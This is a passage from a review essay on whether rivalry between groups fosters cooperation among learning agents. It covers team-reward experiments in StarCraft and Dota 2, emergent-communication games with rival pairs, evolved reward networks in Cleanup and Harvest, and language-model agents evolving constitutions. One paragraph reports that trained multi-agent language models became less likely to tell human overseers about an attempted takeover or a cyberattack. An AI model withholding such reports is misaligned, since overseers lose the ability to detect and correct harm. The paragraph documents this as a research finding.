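Here g<sub>team</sub> is the direction that raises the team's total reward, g<sub>own</sub> is the direction that raises the agent's own, and c is a correction based on how the team direction itself is changing. The program picks the sign of λ so that, near a point where the team's total has stopped improving, the agents settle there if the point is stable and move away if it is not. Of the four sizes of λ tested, 100 worked best. The correction makes each learning step take two to three times as long.

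Agents trained this way won 92.64% of their battles, which Li and colleagues report as 23.61% more than the next best method. That method mixes the group's welfare into each agent's reward, much as team spirit does, and it did better than either purely individual or purely collective training.

The individually rewarded agents also had separate networks and a different training algorithm from the others, which may account for some of the gap. We can't tell from the win rate whether a team lost because its members hung back or because they learned slowly. Still, the enemy was the same in every condition, and the methods that took account of the group's interest could do much better against it.

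The new rule also worked without an opponent, as did training on the players' total reward. In a two-player public goods game, the pair could earn at most 3 units, and earned 2 if neither player contributed. Pairs of individual learners averaged 2.32, those trained on the total averaged 2.81, and those trained with the new rule averaged 2.90.

### When individual rewards work better

A later StarCraft experiment produced nearly the opposite of what one would expect if shared rewards always improved teamwork. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding five units that fought five enemies controlled by the game. Each unit received either a reward in proportion to its share of the damage or the team's average reward. In some runs, the units also couldn't directly observe their own type.

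| Share of battles won | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unit type visible | 48% | 39% |
| Unit type hidden | 39% | 24% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. The difference in the first row is smaller than the variation between runs, but the difference in the second row is clearer. The individually rewarded units also learned to work as a team by concentrating their fire on the same enemy.

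This result probably differs from Li and colleagues' for two reasons. The paper mentions no penalty for dying, so a unit had less reason to save itself at the team's expense. Dealing damage is also a large part of winning a battle, and a unit rewarded for its own damage can tell more easily which of its actions worked. These agents trained for only 4 million steps and still lost most of their battles, so they may have been at the stage of training when OpenAI also preferred a low team spirit.

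An individual reward can work well for the team if it rewards behavior close to what the team needs. Selfish-MMM2, Li and colleagues' version of the battle, rewards each agent for the damage it deals but also penalizes it for dying, and that penalty makes the agent's interests diverge from the team's.

### Changing the strength of the rivalry

To test how the rival team affects cooperation, one could multiply ē, the enemy team's average reward, by a number s in OpenAI Five's reward and vary s from 0 to 1 while holding team spirit fixed. At 0, heroes would get no reward for an enemy's loss in itself, but they would still be rewarded for winning. At 1, the reward would be the one OpenAI used. If heroes made more sacrifices for teammates as s rose, even when those sacrifices did the enemy no harm, the reward formula could not directly explain the increase.

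*Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) trains two large teams, one of which tries to reach a target while the other tries to stop it. Each attacker gets 100 times the increase in the fraction of its team that has arrived alive, and each defender gets the exact negative. In a team of 100, an attacker that dies so that two others can get through raises every attacker's reward, including its own, by a net 1 point. Rewards are fully shared within each team (in effect, a team spirit of 1) and exactly opposed between teams throughout, so the design cannot separate the effect of sharing rewards from the effect of rivalry.

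*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) compares stronger and weaker teams using 7,200 games among nine teams, three of which follow hand-written rules. The stronger teams died less often and stood closer together, so the protective aura of one fighter, the Warrior, covered more of its teammates. They did not kill faster or attack simultaneously more often. These findings are tentative, because the researchers tested 138 measures on nine teams and only one trend held up after they corrected for the number of tests. That trend was that the hand-written teams relied more on one powerful attack by the Warrior.

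The stronger teams in that game stand close together, whereas Liu and colleagues' soccer players spread out as they improved. At one stage OpenAI's heroes moved as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but left resources elsewhere on the map uncollected, so OpenAI began to penalize heroes for leaving their assigned areas. A later test suggested that the penalty had made little difference. We therefore can't infer much about cooperation from how close teammates stand unless we know what the game rewards.

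*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compares cooperative and competitive rewards among individual agents rather than teams. Competition drove the agents further apart and lowered their achievements. A shared reward also lowered them, probably because it gave each agent a noisier signal about its own actions. The competition in this study is closer to rivalry within a group than between groups, and the results give no reason to expect more competition to always lead to more capable behaviour.

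Language models provide the opposite case, a shared reward with no rival team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as an organisation of up to nine agents, with a chief executive who hires specialists. The agents work on tasks such as building software under a time limit, and all learn from the same collective reward. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the agents offered one another more help. Other models did worse on most benchmarks in the same kind of organisation than alone, which suggests that this kind of teamwork takes training.

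The same training may also have affected how the agents treated people outside the organisation. In three test scenarios, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions. But after training, they were less likely to report the problem to human overseers in two of the scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though their experiments did not isolate the cause. No rival organisation was involved, so competition between teams cannot explain either the growth in teamwork or the fall in reporting.

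## Talking pairs of agents trained with and without a rival pair

The Dota 2 and soccer teams always had opponents in training, so they can't show how much teamwork an opponent adds. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares pairs of agents trained alone with pairs trained alongside a rival pair. Each pair had to solve a puzzle by exchanging messages. The winning pairs solved many more new puzzles than pairs without a rival, and Liang and colleagues conclude that competition helps agents to communicate. But the losing pairs did badly, and averaging winners and losers removes most of the improvement.

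### A game that requires a language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) introduced the puzzle, called Task & Talk, in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One agent, the answerer, sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as a red filled square. Each feature has four possible values, so there are 64 objects. The other agent, the asker, can't see the object but knows which two features it has to name. The asker sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. After two of these exchanges, the asker guesses both features. A random guess would be right one time in 16.

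The asker doesn't know the object and the answerer doesn't know the question, so the pair can only succeed by talking. Both agents get the same reward, and the penalty for a wrong guess is ten times the reward for a correct one. The symbols mean nothing at first, but training gradually reinforces whatever use of them leads to correct guesses. In one language that emerged, the asker sent Y to ask about shape and X to ask about colour. For a red square, the answerer replied 2 for "square" and 4 for "red".

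Agents with plenty of symbols don't need such a language. When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a private code for each object. The pair got every familiar object right but only 25.6% of new ones, for which it had no code. The researchers then cut the asker to three symbols and the answerer to four, and erased the answerer's memory between rounds so that it couldn't use a symbol differently the second time. Two replies using four symbols can distinguish 16 cases, which is enough for any two features but not for 64 objects, so the answerer has to pay attention to the question. With these limits, the pair got 74.4% of new objects right.

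### Three ways to add a rival

Liang and colleagues kept the small vocabularies and the forgetful answerer. In their version, Task, Talk & Compete, two pairs play side by side, each with its own object and its own question. The researchers connected the pairs in up to three ways.

The most direct connection was a relative reward, which makes a mistake worse if the rivals got their own puzzle right:

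| Reward to a pair | Rivals right | Rivals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pair right | +1 | +1 |
| Pair wrong | −100 | −10 |

A correct pair earns the same whatever its rivals do, so the rivals affect only the penalty for a mistake. A pair loses an average of 55 units for a mistake if its rivals are right half the time, and 91 if they are right 90% of the time. For a pair that can't hear its rivals, this is equivalent on average to training alone with a penalty that grows as training goes on. Replacing the rivals with a coin weighted to match their success rate would have the same effect.

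The researchers could also let each agent overhear the rival pair's conversation during about half of training. They could also show each pair the rivals' task, so that the asker knew the rivals' question and the answerer saw the rivals' object. In the final tests they replaced all this information with zeros, so a pair couldn't do better just because it knew more.

Training alternated between cooperation and competition. One pair practised alone, then the other did, and then both trained together with the connections switched on. This cycle repeated until one pair got all its training puzzles right, up to a limit of 100,000 cycles. Liang and colleagues called the first pair to do so the winner and focused their analysis on it. As they describe the procedure, each competing pair learns twice per cycle, once alone and once with its rivals, while a pair without rivals learns once. Some of the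 winners' faster progress may therefore be due to extra practice.

Four control conditions had no connection between pairs. The first was the ordinary game with a single pair. The second had a single pair that always lost 100 units for a mistake, to check whether the harsher penalty was what helped. The third had a single pair with about twice as many adjustable parameters, because the competing agents needed larger networks to take in the extra information. In the fourth, two pairs trained independently, and the researchers tested whichever had done better on a separate set of validation puzzles, to measure how much improvement came from having two chances to get a good pair.

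### Winners, losers and averages

Liang and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives accuracy on new objects. The last column is the simple average of the winners' and losers' figures.

| Condition | Do rivals affect the reward? | Winners | Losers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | no rivals | 45.6% | – | 45.6% |
| One pair, harsher penalty | no rivals | 49.7% | – | 49.7% |
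| One pair, larger networks | no rivals | 53.3% | – | 53.3% |
| Two independent pairs | no | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48% |
| Rivals' task | no | 53.1% | 41.7% | 47% |
| Overhearing | no | 65.7% | 23.1% | 44% |
| Overhearing and rivals' task | no | 75.8% | 41.1% | 58% |
| Relative reward | yes | 68.5% | 43.8% | 56% |
| Relative reward and rivals' task | yes | 68.9% | 26.7% | 48% |
| Relative reward and overhearing | yes | 78.3% | 28.3% | 53% |
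| All three | yes | 77.2% | 28.9% | 53% |

Winning pairs trained with a relative reward and overhearing got 78.3% of new objects right, compared with 45.6% for pairs trained alone. The winning pair also got every training puzzle right in all ten runs, while lone pairs averaged 88.5%.

But choosing the better of two pairs raises the score even if neither pair affects the other. If the lone pairs' results followed a bell curve with their average of 45.6% and a standard deviation of 18.9 points, the better of two such pairs would average about 56%, close to the 57.8% that Liang and colleagues found for independent pairs. The 78.3% should therefore be compared with 57.8%, which still leaves a gain of about 20 points.

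Much of that gain came from the wider gap between winners and losers, which was about 20 points for independent pairs and 50 points for pairs with a relative reward and overhearing. The average was only slightly higher for the latter, at 53% against 48% for independent pairs. If competition mainly makes one pair better and the other worse, it will improve the winners' results without making pairs better at cooperating in general.

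Liang and colleagues accept that the winning pair's success hurts the losing pair, which they describe as an auxiliary team that helps the winners. This makes sense if the aim is to produce one good pair, because an engineer can train two and discard the worse one. But parochial altruism theory is about groups in general, so the losers' results matter too. Those results might have been better if the losers' training hadn't stopped as soon as the winners finished. The average may therefore understate the benefit of competition, and letting both pairs finish training would show by how much.

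The differences are also uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 28.5 points for the better independent pairs and 10.7 for the winners with a relative reward and overhearing. With ten runs of each, the 20-point gap between them is only about twice its standard error. The gain from a relative reward alone, 10.7 points, is about equal to its standard error. The 5-point difference between averages could easily be due to chance.

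Kottur and colleagues' single pair, with the same vocabulary and no rival, had reached 74.4%, only 4 points below the best winners. Liang and colleagues' lone pairs scored far lower. Kottur and colleagues' figure may have come from an unusually good run. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that results in this game vary considerably between training runs and between random sets of test objects, and that Kottur and colleagues had not reported this variation.

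Liang and colleagues also found that competition helped with larger vocabularies. With 64 symbols per agent, single pairs got 22.6% of new objects right, while winners with all three connections got 47.5%. They don't report the losers' accuracy in these experiments, or results for two independent pairs, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from picking the winner.

### Did the agents communicate better?

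Because accuracy doesn't directly show how well two agents communicate, Liang and colleagues measured instantaneous coordination, which is how much an observer can learn about the asker's guess from the answerer's message. It is zero if the message and guess are unrelated.

| Condition | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.675 | – |
| Two independent pairs | 0.719 | 0.691 |
| Relative reward | 0.793 | 0.776 |
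| Relative reward and overhearing | 0.814 | 0.743 |
| All three | 0.834 | 0.740 |

The average of winners and losers rose from about 0.71 for independent pairs to about 0.78 with a relative reward. This is better evidence for competition than the accuracy figures, because the losers improved too. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so the difference is still uncertain after ten runs.

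The losing pairs with a relative reward and overhearing scored higher on this measure than the lone pairs, but got only 28.3% of new objects right. Their guesses depended on their messages, but this didn't help much with unfamiliar objects.

### Rivalry or information?

In three of the seven conditions that Liang and colleagues call competitive, a pair could overhear its rivals, see their task or both, but the rivals had no effect on its reward. The condition with both had the highest average of all, 58%. The three conditions without a relative reward averaged about 50%, and the four with one averaged about 53%.

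People sometimes cooperate more when they merely learn how another group is doing, as in Böhm and Rockenbach's experiment in Erfurt. These agents, however, learn only from their reward. Without a relative reward, training gives them no incentive to outperform the other pair, so overhearing it can only change the information their networks receive.

Liang and colleagues think that overhearing helped most because it carried more information than a reward or a single object. The extra symbols may also have acted as random noise, which can stop a network from memorizing its training examples. Either explanation would account for the better results on new objects without appealing to rivalry. One test would be to feed the agents random symbols, or a recording of a pair that had trained earlier, much as Jordan and colleagues used a random number in place of a rival group. If real rivals did no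 better than a recording, the benefit would come from the information or the noise.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* suggests that competition can also give agents less chance to learn from one another if it drives them apart. Liang and colleagues' agents could overhear their rivals no matter how badly they were losing.

Cogswell and colleagues improved the same kind of language without a rival pair. They trained five askers and five answerers, matching them at random, and regularly replaced one of each with a beginner. Beginners had to learn the language from agents that already knew it, which favoured languages that were easy to learn. On a harder test with new combinations of features, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Populations without replacement also usually did better than single pairs, though often not by much. Having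 several partners can therefore help agents develop a better language even without competition.

### Coordination without sacrifice

The agents in a Task & Talk pair share a reward, with or without rivals, so they face no social dilemma and only have to agree on what their symbols mean. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of research on agents that invent languages, explains that agents can lie because sending a message carries no penalty and doesn't commit the sender to anything. When agents' interests differ, theory doesn't guarantee meaningful communication.

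Liang and colleagues' experiment therefore meets only one of the requirements for a full test of the theory, a comparison with and without a rival. To add a social dilemma, one could reward each agent separately and subtract a small penalty from the answerer's reward for each informative reply. If answerers with a rival pair kept sending informative replies at higher penalties than answerers without one, that would be evidence that competition can produce sacrifice.

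There seems to be no direct replication of *Task, Talk & Compete*. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review of this research, cites it as showing that competition can improve communication and performance. The review defines competition as a zero-sum game in which one team's victory is the worst outcome for the others. The game in *Task, Talk & Compete* doesn't fit this definition, since both pairs earn the full reward if both are right.

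### What happened to the rivals

The losing pairs often did worse than pairs without rivals, but this doesn't show that the winners harmed them. The losers' lowest accuracy, 23.1%, came in the condition with overhearing alone, where no pair could gain from its rivals' failure. The early end to training is a simpler explanation for the losers' poor results.

With a relative reward, a pair gains from its rivals' failure only when it makes a mistake itself, because it then loses 10 units instead of 100. If the rivals can overhear, the pair can also cause them to fail by sending confusing symbols. Liang and colleagues didn't check whether any pair learned to do this. They could have compared the rivals' accuracy with and without the overheard messages. Even if a pair had learned to confuse its rivals, the cause would be the reward rule, as in Dota 2.

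A simulation in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) compares hostility with and without a second group. Its agents need company, certainty and competence, and can fight one another. In one example run with two groups, most fighting within a group happened near the beginning, and later violence was mainly against the other group. Groups became more cohesive than in the version with only one group. The paper attributes this partly to the rival group making agents move around more, so that they met members of their own group more often. A lone agent in need of company would also sometimes cling to a member of the opposing group.

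## Reward functions selected by the success of groups

In Choi and Bowles's simulation of war and altruism, generous groups spread by killing their neighbours and settling on their land. Groups can also compete without meeting, if whatever makes a group successful gets copied more often. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to learning agents. It comes closer to the evolutionary theory than other work on artificial agents, because its agents face a social dilemma and selection between groups shapes their reward functions.

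### Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents at a time play on a small grid, earning a point for each apple they pick. In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a separate reservoir, slowing the apples' growth until none grow at all. The game starts in that state, so no agent can pick apples until one cleans the reservoir. Cleaning earns no points, and while one agent cleans, the others can pick the apples.

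In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. An agent that leaves the last few apples keeps the patch alive for everyone, but another agent can take those apples.

Each game lasts 1,000 steps. Agents can also "tag" one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim. Agents could use tagging to punish free riders, but each tag lowers the group's total by 51 points.

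Agents that learned only from their own points did badly. A group of five scored about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they would get by picking apples as fast as they could.

### An inner reward

Wang and colleagues then gave each agent an additional, inner reward that depends on how all five players are doing. The agent's total reward is

r + u(f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>5</sub>),

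where r is its own points and each f is one player's recent earnings. An apple counts fully when a player picks it and fades by 2.5% a step, so it counts half as much after about 27 steps. A very small neural network, with 14 adjustable numbers, turns the five f's into the inner reward u.

Depending on those numbers, the agent's inner reward may rise, stay the same or fall when other agents succeed. An agent whose inner reward rises can learn to clean, because the others start eating soon afterwards. The inner reward works much like team spirit in Dota 2, except that evolution chooses the network, whereas the designers of OpenAI Five chose team spirit.

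The system has two timescales. On the fast one, an agent learns by reinforcement to increase its total reward while its reward network stays fixed. On the slow one, the program compares reward networks and replaces the less successful ones with slightly altered copies of the more successful ones, much as the soccer agents' reward weights evolved. The program measures success only by apples and tagging penalties, so a network can't succeed just by producing a large inner reward.

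Evolution can also help agents learn from delayed consequences. In Harvest, overpicking brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, which makes it hard for a learner to connect the two. The evolved reward network can immediately reward the agent for behavior that benefits the group in the long run.

### Whose success counts

The earlier public goods example shows why the method of selection matters. A free rider whose three teammates give everything finishes with 44 tokens, and each teammate with 24. If each player's reward network made it generous or selfish, a program that copied the networks of the richest individuals would copy the free rider's, and generosity would die out.

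Now suppose that all four players in a group have the same network, and the program copies networks according to the group's total. A group with a generous network earns 128 tokens and a group with a selfish one earns 80, so the program favors the generous network. No free rider can benefit from it, because everyone in the group has the same network.

Wang and colleagues tested both individual and shared reward networks. In the individual version, each of 50 agents had its own reward network, and that agent's points determined whether the network was copied. In the shared version, the program kept a separate population of reward networks, drew one for each game and gave it to all five players. The group's total points then determined whether that network was copied. The players' other networks, which control their behaviour, were still selected on individual points, so some selection for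 selfishness remained.

They also varied who played with whom. Usually the program picked five agents at random, but in some runs it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar ones together. Agents ranked higher in Cleanup if they had spent more steps cleaning, and in Harvest if they had earned less than their group's average. Biologists call this kind of grouping assortment, and it protects cooperators from free riders if the signal of cooperativeness is reliable.

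| Inner reward | Grouping | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | similar agents together | the same |
| One network per agent | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One network per agent | similar agents together | very high in both |
| One network shared by the group | random | about as high as in the row above |

The shared network also did as well as a reward from earlier work that researchers had designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality. Sorting the agents had no effect without an inner reward, presumably because each agent still learned to stop cleaning, whichever agents it was grouped with. An inner reward had little effect unless the agents were sorted or the network was shared, because it otherwise evolved to be selfish.

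The shared-network condition made two changes at once, giving all five players the same network and scoring that network by the group's total. The first change alone may have been enough. If all five players have the same network, their average individual score is a fifth of the group's total, so scoring networks by their carriers' own points would rank them the same way. Both successful conditions grouped agents with similar motives, which altruism needs according to evolutionary theory. Wang and colleagues didn't report a condition that scored individual networks by their group's total, which would have been needed to test each change separately.

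Agents can learn to cooperate in Cleanup without group selection. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists several inner rewards that also led agents to cooperate there, including one for imitating how nice the other players are.

### What the agents came to want

In Harvest, agents with the shared network picked apples slowly enough for them to grow back and earned nearly equal amounts. They tagged one another less than agents with individual networks did, which makes sense because each tag lowers the group's total score by 51 points. Agents without an inner reward stripped the patches very quickly. Earnings were less equal in Cleanup even when the group did well, perhaps because some agents cleaned while others ate.

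Another version of the inner reward used what each agent expected to earn instead of what it had recently earned. When the group shared the network, this version did better than no inner reward, but it was less stable than the version based on recent earnings and generally did worse. It could work only once the agents had learned to predict their earnings.

The networks that evolved in the two games were different. In Cleanup, one of the network's two internal units had almost no influence, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, both units had a large influence, in opposite directions. The problem in that game is that everyone takes apples too fast, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed some way to keep others from taking too many.

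The agents could see exactly what everyone had earned, which people and most real machines can't. Noisy or dishonest signals might have made the inner reward much less useful.

### Competing only to be copied

In this experiment, the apples one group collects don't reduce another group's supply, and agents can't see, help or attack members of other groups. The groups compete only when the program selects which reward networks to copy. The number of networks is fixed, so one can spread only by replacing another.

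This competition was much milder than war but still enough to favour altruism, which counts against the idea that altruism can spread only if groups fight. Choi and Bowles's rules kept prosperous, peaceful groups from spreading their altruism. Wang and colleagues removed that restriction, and groups that did well in peace passed on their motives.

The experiment can't show whether group selection makes agents hostile to outsiders, because it includes none. Agents also couldn't form lasting loyalties within a group, because the inner reward didn't single out any player except the agent itself and the players changed from game to game.

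The experiment also gives little evidence about rivalry as a motive, because the agents don't know that other groups exist. All the pressure comes from the program's standard of success. One could instead keep a single reward network, try small changes to it and accept those that raised its group's total, which would favor generosity for the same reason with no other group to beat. Similarly, Jordan and colleagues' random threshold raised people's contributions about as much as a rival group did.

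It is also unclear whether this is group selection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from the standard theory, in which lower-level units stay with their group. In their method, an agent gets a new reward network and new companions for every game. They compare the network to a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that follow it prosper, whatever happens to the individuals in them. This comparison fits the learned account of parochial altruism better than the genetic one.

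### Populations that grow where they succeed

In another experiment, population size changed with success. The method in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow when incomes rise. Agents of the same "species" share one neural network. The program spreads 960 agents over as many as 60 separate copies of a game, called islands, and moves each species toward the islands where it does well.

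If μ<sub>i</sub> is the share of a species on island i, φ<sub>i</sub> is what its members earn there and φ̄ is their average over all islands, then the species' preference for the island changes by

αμ<sub>i</sub>(φ<sub>i</sub> − φ̄),

where α sets the speed. The full rule also keeps a few members on poor islands. With a quarter of its members on an island where they earn 12, and an average of 8 overall, the species' preference for that island rises by α. More of its members will play there next time, which may crowd the island and lower their earnings, so they have to find something better to do.

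A game called Clamity shows why this can be useful. Each agent is a young clam that can swim until it settles, then stays put, grows a shell and filters food. Settling immediately gives a decent reward, but much richer spots are more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone always settled at once, and a bonus for curiosity didn't reliably help. In a crowd, clams that settle too close together get no food, so they spread out and eventually find the rich spots. Agents trained this way went straight to the rich spots even when tested alone. Agents trained in groups fixed at 32 also found them, but less consistently, and later forgot.

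The other game, Allelopathy, rewards division of labour. Agents eat two kinds of shrub, each of which slows the other's growth, and earn more by sticking to one kind. An agent that eats only one kind therefore helps those that eat the other. Four species did better than one, in total and per head, because each could specialise. In one version, a common shrub was worth at most 8 points and a rare one up to 250. Leibo and colleagues call this a social dilemma because agents that eat the rare kind are better off, though each group benefits from the other. But an agent may eat the common kind because its species learned to do so first, so the result is better evidence of specialisation than of sacrifice.

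Leibo and colleagues describe the population rule as a model of migration that is closer to "hard" than to "soft" selection. Under soft selection, each place's population is limited locally, so a successful group doesn't grow at the expense of others. Under hard selection, a place's numbers depend on success across the whole population. Prosperous places fill up while poor ones empty, so a group's success can have a greater effect.

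But each species in this system always has the same total number of members, so none can replace another. A species also moves towards islands where its own members earn more, whatever the island as a whole earns, so a species that exploited its neighbours would move to the islands where it did so. Competition made these agents explore and specialise, but the rule doesn't select for altruism the way the shared reward network does. As in Cleanup, agents on different islands never meet.

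### Copying successful groups

Recent theory supports the idea that it matters whether people copy a group or an individual. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) models people who belong to several groups, play a public goods game in each and then imitate someone. Some pick one of their groups at random and copy a successful member. Others pick a successful group and copy any member, whether or not that member contributed. A third type copies a successful member of a successful group.

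The paper calculates how productive the common pot must be before cooperators outnumber defectors. It measures productivity as the multiplier divided by the average group size, which is essentially the return m that a giver gets back on each token. The dilemma exists only while this return is below 1. Across five networks of politicians, the threshold averaged 0.10 when people copied successful groups, 0.85 when they considered both groups and individuals, and 1.21 when they copied successful individuals. Copying individuals therefore favoured cooperation only once giving was profitable anyway. Copying groups works because a free rider in a successful group is no more likely to be imitated than a giver in the same group.

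When people could also copy one another's rule for choosing whom to copy, cooperators tended to adopt the rule of copying groups. The model includes no fighting or dislike between groups. The calculations assume that success only weakly influences whom people copy, though simulations also tested stronger influence.

Selection on individuals can occasionally have a similar effect if groups are small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. They then simulated 512 users who switched to the model and instruction of someone earning more. The table shows the share of users who ended up with collective instructions and the players' total earnings, scaled from 0% (the lowest total the game allows) to 100% (the highest).

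| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains the better results in small groups in two of the games. If half of the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective by chance, and such a group may do well enough for others to copy its members. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective. But in the public goods game, the pot was doubled regardless of group size, so a giver got back half of a contribution in a group of four and only 3% in a group of 64. Cooperation may have survived in small groups just because it required less sacrifice.

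### Selecting rules for a whole society

Language models also make it possible to evolve written rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared list of rules, called a constitution. The agents gathered materials for two building projects, three agents to each, and every ten turns the game eliminated whoever had contributed least. A language model repeatedly rewrote the constitution, and the program kept versions that gave the whole society a high score. The score rewarded finished work and survival and penalised aggression.

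The best constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for one that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for one that a stronger model wrote in a single attempt. Agents finished 91% of the work and never attacked one another, although harming a rival could have saved them from elimination. The method resembles the shared reward network, since every member follows the same rules and the group's success decides whether those rules survive. But the score penalised aggression, which partly explains the peace between the two teams.

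Unlike the reward networks, a language model that rewrites rules may tend to write cooperative ones whether or not selection favours them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem about an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the best half of a population of language-model agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose with one model, fell with another and was unreliable with a third. The market study therefore includes a condition without selection, to show the effect of rewriting alone.

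### Selecting for a lead over a rival

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a second group within reach, which the Cleanup experiment lacked. They put two factions of three agents, Blue and Red, on the same grid and gave each its own constitution. Agents could attack and steal. A faction's score fell if its members attacked one another, but not if they attacked the other faction.

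Blue kept the peaceful constitution from the earlier study, while Red's evolved from a hostile one. Selecting only for Red's own score led Red to build its own projects instead of attacking its rival, even though it had nothing to lose by attacking. Red's score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 within seven generations, and the two factions' scores were almost unrelated.

The researchers then selected Red's rules by its lead over Blue, so that lowering Blue's score counted as much as raising its own. This produced the adversarial behaviour they were looking for, but Red never overtook Blue in 30 generations. In the generations for which the paper lists scores, Red scored between 0.21 and 0.46, lower than the 0.49 to 0.60 at which it had settled before this change.

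In another test, selection rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score. With two trial games per constitution, Red's rules gradually drifted back toward productive work, although selection did not reward it. With five trial games, the rules stayed hostile. The researchers attribute the drift partly to noisy scores and partly to the language model's tendencies when it rewrites rules, the bias that the market study warns about.

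These comparisons suggest that groups can compete without becoming hostile, even when they can reach each other, as long as selection doesn't reward a group for its rival's losses. The evidence is preliminary because the main results come from single runs, and because agents had a harder time targeting rivals when they couldn't see which faction anyone belonged to. In pilot runs where each faction evolved on its own score, both scores collapsed toward zero within 15 generations, so leaving the rival's losses out of the score doesn't guarantee that either side will do well.

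## Teams of learning agents that do not compete

To test whether teams need a rival to cooperate, researchers have to study teams that have none. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* divides a population of learning agents into teams whose members share rewards, but no team gains anything by outdoing another. David Radke and his co-authors took the idea from organisational psychology, which studies "teams of teams" such as the departments of a company.

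Each agent has its own network and learns from its own experience, but its reward is the average of what its team earned. All agents have the same interest if the whole population forms one team, and they are ordinary selfish learners if every team has one member. Most of the experiments fall between these extremes, so agents interact with both teammates and members of other teams.

### When helping a random partner pays

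In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Suppose its team has n members. If the partner is a teammate, the team's total rises by b − c and each member's reward by (b − c)/n. If the partner is a stranger, the team loses c and each member loses c/n. If ν is the probability that a partner is a teammate, an agent that helps whomever it meets changes its reward by an average of

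[ν(b − c) − (1 − ν)c]/n = (νb − c)/n.

Helping is therefore worthwhile if ν is greater than c/b. In the experiment, a partner was equally likely to come from any team, so ν was the team's share of the population. With 30 agents and a benefit five times the cost, helping everyone is worthwhile only for teams with more than six members.

The paper gives a stricter condition, that ν must be at least 2c/(b + c), which would require teams of ten. This looks like a mistake. The condition splits the gain from helping a teammate between two players but assigns the helper the full cost of helping a stranger, when the whole team shares both the gain and the cost. Under the paper's condition, agents had an incentive to defect in 13 of the 18 combinations of team size and benefit that the paper tested. Under the corrected condition, they had an incentive to defect in nine and were indifferent in three.

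Both rules assume that an agent doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate, but these agents could see the number of their partner's team. An agent that uses this information does best to help every teammate and no strangers, whatever the size of its team. The table shows the change in an agent's reward when there are five teams of six and helping costs 1:

| Benefit to partner | Helping a teammate | Helping a stranger | Helping everyone, average per meeting |
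|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 5 | +0.67 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.50 | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Sharing rewards thus removes the dilemma within teams but not between them. At a benefit of 5, an agent earns an average of 4 per round of meetings if everyone helps everyone, and 0.8 if agents help only their teammates. Yet each team would earn even more if its members refused to help other teams while those teams kept helping them.

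### How agents treated strangers

The researchers trained 30 agents for a million episodes and repeated each experiment five times. Selfish agents, which had no teammates, learned to defect. Agents in teams quickly learned to cooperate with their teammates at every benefit level tested, and they earned more than the selfish agents under every team structure.

With five teams of six and a benefit of 2, agents could tell strangers from teammates and treated strangers worse, defecting on them. At a benefit of 5, they learned to cooperate with strangers too. Teams of every other size did the same at benefits of 5 and 10, so all these populations earned nearly as much as one in which everyone shared the same reward.

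It is hard to explain why agents helped strangers, because helping always lowered the helper's reward. The paper calls their behaviour "reciprocally pro-social", but an agent never saw what its partner did, so it could not return a favour or punish a defection. Helping also lowered the agent's reward by the same amount whether or not the stranger helped.

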